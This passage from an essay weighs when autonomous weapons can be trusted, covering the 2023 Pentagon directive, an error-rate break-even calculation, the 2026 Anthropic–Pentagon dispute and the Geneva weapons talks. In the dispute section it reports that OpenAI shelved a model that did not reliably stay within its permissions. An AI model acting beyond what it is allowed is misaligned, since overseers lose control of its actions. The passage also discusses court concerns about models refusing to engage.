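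The rules on testing are more specific. Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, and show that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it would have to break off.

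The directive requires the services to teach operators and commanders what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and to review that training periodically. The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the weapon's status and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Like the British rulebook, the directive does not require operators to learn why the weapon acts as it does.

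Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. An army running out of other weapons can probably always claim urgent need, though the legal review is still required.

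President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged officials to use the update to tighten the directive's definitions. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

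Other documents suggest that Pentagon policy is moving toward greater autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's warning that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person always takes part in critical decisions. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a path to an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, and that the Army then set fiscal 2028 as its target for fielding "autonomous fires". Deadlines like these will put pressure on the officers who must decide whether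 they trust a weapon enough to use it.

The directive is only a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. Congress may still legislate. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### More benefit than harm

The third standard compares what an army gains from a weapon's correct attacks with the harm from its wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of attacks that hit valid targets, and let *r* be how many times as bad a wrongful attack is as a missed valid one. Using the weapon does more good than harm if

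*p* > *r*(1 − *p*), which means *p* > *r*/(1 + *r*)

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed valid one, *p* must exceed 9/10, so more than 90% of attacks must be right. The platoon's drone meets this threshold, at 92%. Counting each right attack as a gain of 1 and each wrongful attack as a loss of 9, the drone gains 92 and loses 8 × 9 = 72 in 100 attacks, for a net gain of 20. At 88%, it would gain 88 and lose 12 × 9 = 108, for a net loss of 20.

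| How many times as bad a wrongful attack is | Share of attacks that must be right |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 9% |
| 1 | more than 50% |
| 9 | more than 90% |
| 99 | more than 99% |
| 999 | more than 99.9% |

The top row might suit a gun on a ship under missile attack in empty sea, where firing at debris wastes ammunition but failing to fire could kill the crew. The same gun might belong in the bottom row if the ship were under an airliner route.

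The required percentage is the share of the weapon's attacks that must be correct, not the share of objects its software must classify correctly. The drone that classified 98% of vehicles correctly would fail on the road where 50 vehicles in 1,000 were military, because only 72% of its attacks there were correct. It would pass only if more than about 155 vehicles in 1,000 were military.

An estimate of *p* from 60 trials would also be too rough to distinguish a drone that is right 92% of the time from one right 88%. And passing shows only that the weapon is better than doing nothing. If a piloted drone would be right 97% of the time on the same mission, the commander should send that one.

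Most seriously, the calculation leaves out who is harmed by the errors. Suppose the platoon's drone makes its 100 attacks in two districts, and people in the southern district drive old army lorries, which the software confuses with lorries still in military use.

| District | Attacks | Right | Wrong | Net benefit when *r* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 78 | 2 | 60 |
| South | 20 | 14 | 6 | −40 |
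| Both | 100 | 92 | 8 | 20 |

The drone passes overall because its gains in the north outweigh the harm in the south. The southern district has a fifth of the attacks but three quarters of the mistakes. The commander could raise the net benefit from 20 to 60 by using the drone only in the north. If the people with old lorries lived all over both districts, he would not have that option. The total would still be positive, but those people would still be harmed for everyone else's benefit.

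The people who gain from the attacks usually also choose *r*. An officer whose soldiers are under fire may honestly think that nine is generous, while a family in the southern district, whom nobody consults, might say 999. The calculation also treats a mistaken attack on an empty car as equal to one on a bus, unless someone assigns them different values.

The sum is not a legal justification either. The rule of proportionality applies to each attack separately, and a commander may not attack people he believes are civilians, whatever he gains elsewhere. The break-even figure is therefore more useful for rejecting weapons than for approving them. If a drone falls short of that figure even with a ratio its own army chose, the army has no case for using it.

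### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute over AI contracts was partly about the same two kinds of error. The Pentagon already used Anthropic's models widely, for work such as intelligence analysis and planning, but the company did not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

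Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and said that the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work together on making the systems more reliable. He also compared the weapons with soldiers, arguing that without proper oversight they cannot be relied on for the judgment that trained troops show every day.

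Amodei gave no error rate or threshold, so outsiders cannot check how far short he thinks the models fall. In September OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its permissions, which gives him some support. But his claim is about general models, not the much simpler software that recognises vehicles.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement. Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the Pentagon wanted only to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. Emil Michael, an under secretary, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. Nolan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the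 two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous". OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts covering all lawful purposes, though OpenAI's chief executive told staff that he would seek the same limits as Anthropic.

In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

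The DC Circuit majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic had trained restrictions into the model, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Amodei had warned mainly about weapons that endanger troops and civilians by acting when they should not. Both are failures of reliability, and how much each matters depends on the task. Failing to fire is more serious for a missile defence system, where it could mean losing a ship, than for a drone over a town, where it usually means only losing a target.

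The court's concern about predictability is reasonable, because a crew that does not know a manufacturer's built-in restrictions cannot foresee when its system will stop. Telling crews about the restrictions would solve much of that problem. The evidence for the risk was also fairly weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

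Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged it to refuse on 18 November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling does not settle whether frontier models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

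### Never enough

These percentages don't matter to people who hold the fourth standard. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that because machines have neither morality nor mortality, they should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, it would be wrong to use even a drone that never made a mistake, however well its operator was trained.

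Neither an artillery shell nor an autonomous weapon understands death, but the gunner who fires a shell has decided whom to fire at. Defenders and critics of autonomous weapons disagree largely about whether a commander who sends one out has made that kind of decision. The commander has decided to attack whatever matches a profile in a certain area. Defenders think this is enough, because soldiers have always fired at positions without knowing who was in them. Critics reply that nobody considered whether to kill the particular person the weapon attacks.

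Pfaff accepts that the developer, the manufacturer and the operator could do everything right and the machine could still kill someone unjustly, leaving nobody to blame. He cites Hin-Yan Liu, who compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. International law makes it a crime to recruit children however they behave in battle, and Liu argues that this is partly because children cannot be held responsible for what they do. If so, deploying a machine that cannot be held responsible should also be a crime.

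Pfaff replies that armies often fail to punish soldiers who are plainly guilty, which weakens the law just as much. He admits that a state can remove the obstacles to punishing a guilty soldier, whereas with an autonomous weapon there may be no guilty person to find. He proposes spreading responsibility among everyone who designs, buys, commands and operates the weapon. This would help if each of them had a definite duty, such as testing the drone in snow, but when responsibility is shared, it can easily happen that no one is held responsible.

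If a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would on the same mission, a complete refusal to use autonomous weapons means that more civilians die. Someone can still support a complete refusal, as many people oppose torture even where it might save lives, but should acknowledge those deaths. The refusal is also hard to apply to a gun that shoots down missiles and kills nobody when it works. Most of the moral argument concerns weapons that attack people.

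### What states agreed in Geneva

The Red Cross combines the second and fourth standards. Anews reports that it wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In its 2021 position, the Red Cross described unpredictable weapons as those whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. This test concerns effects, so nobody would have to foresee a weapon's every movement. It covers both design and use, so a drone that is legal over open sea could be illegal over a town.

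The word "sufficiently" leaves states nearly as much room for interpretation as "appropriate" does in the American directive. A government could declare its weapon predictable and keep the test results secret. A prohibition would be stronger if it required states to show other governments the conditions under which they had tested their weapons, or at least to record those conditions for a later inquiry.

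Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2023 the convention's group of governmental experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use, and give operators appropriate training and instructions. The group finished a longer text in September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, said the text sets out "elements for an instrument" and urged states to negotiate a binding protocol within a year.

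States did not agree to that at their conference in November, but gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a treaty was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations a month before the conference. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. Human Rights Watch blames the long stalemate largely on states that exploit the requirement for consensus. That requirement could also let a few governments weaken whatever the experts produce by 2028.

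### Whom the weapons are for

A weapon could meet the first three standards and still serve an unjust war. *Trusting technology to wage war* argues that military discussions of trust sideline this problem. It finds that American, British and Australian defence documents treat trust mainly as something armed forces need in order to adopt new technology. The discussion leaves out whom they will use the technology against and what they aim to achieve.

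Its examples include the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, which says that trust "enables rapid adoption", and a British strategy, which says that questions of ethics and trust should not impede legitimate development. An American naval committee wrote that adversaries would almost certainly tolerate less trust in their machines, and Australian documents contrast the trustworthiness of democracies with the lower standards of their enemies. A reader could conclude that a weapon is acceptable because a democracy built it carefully.

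The study chose documents that mention trust, so naturally trust is prominent in them. Engineers who write about testing a drone can't be expected to settle whether their country should go to war, which parliaments and courts may ask elsewhere. But the criticism applies to arguments that move from "soldiers can trust this weapon" to "the army may use it". Roff and Danks explain how a unit could come to trust a weapon, and their explanation would apply equally to a unit occupying a country it had no right to enter.

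Somebody chooses how many missed targets to accept to avoid one wrongful attack, which objects go into the target profile, and which districts the drone will search. In Zaporizhzhia, somebody included propane tanks in the profile. An army could answer part of the criticism of autonomous weapons by publishing who makes these choices and what they chose, at least for the types of target and the areas it rules out. Most armies would object that the enemy would then move its vehicles into the excluded areas.
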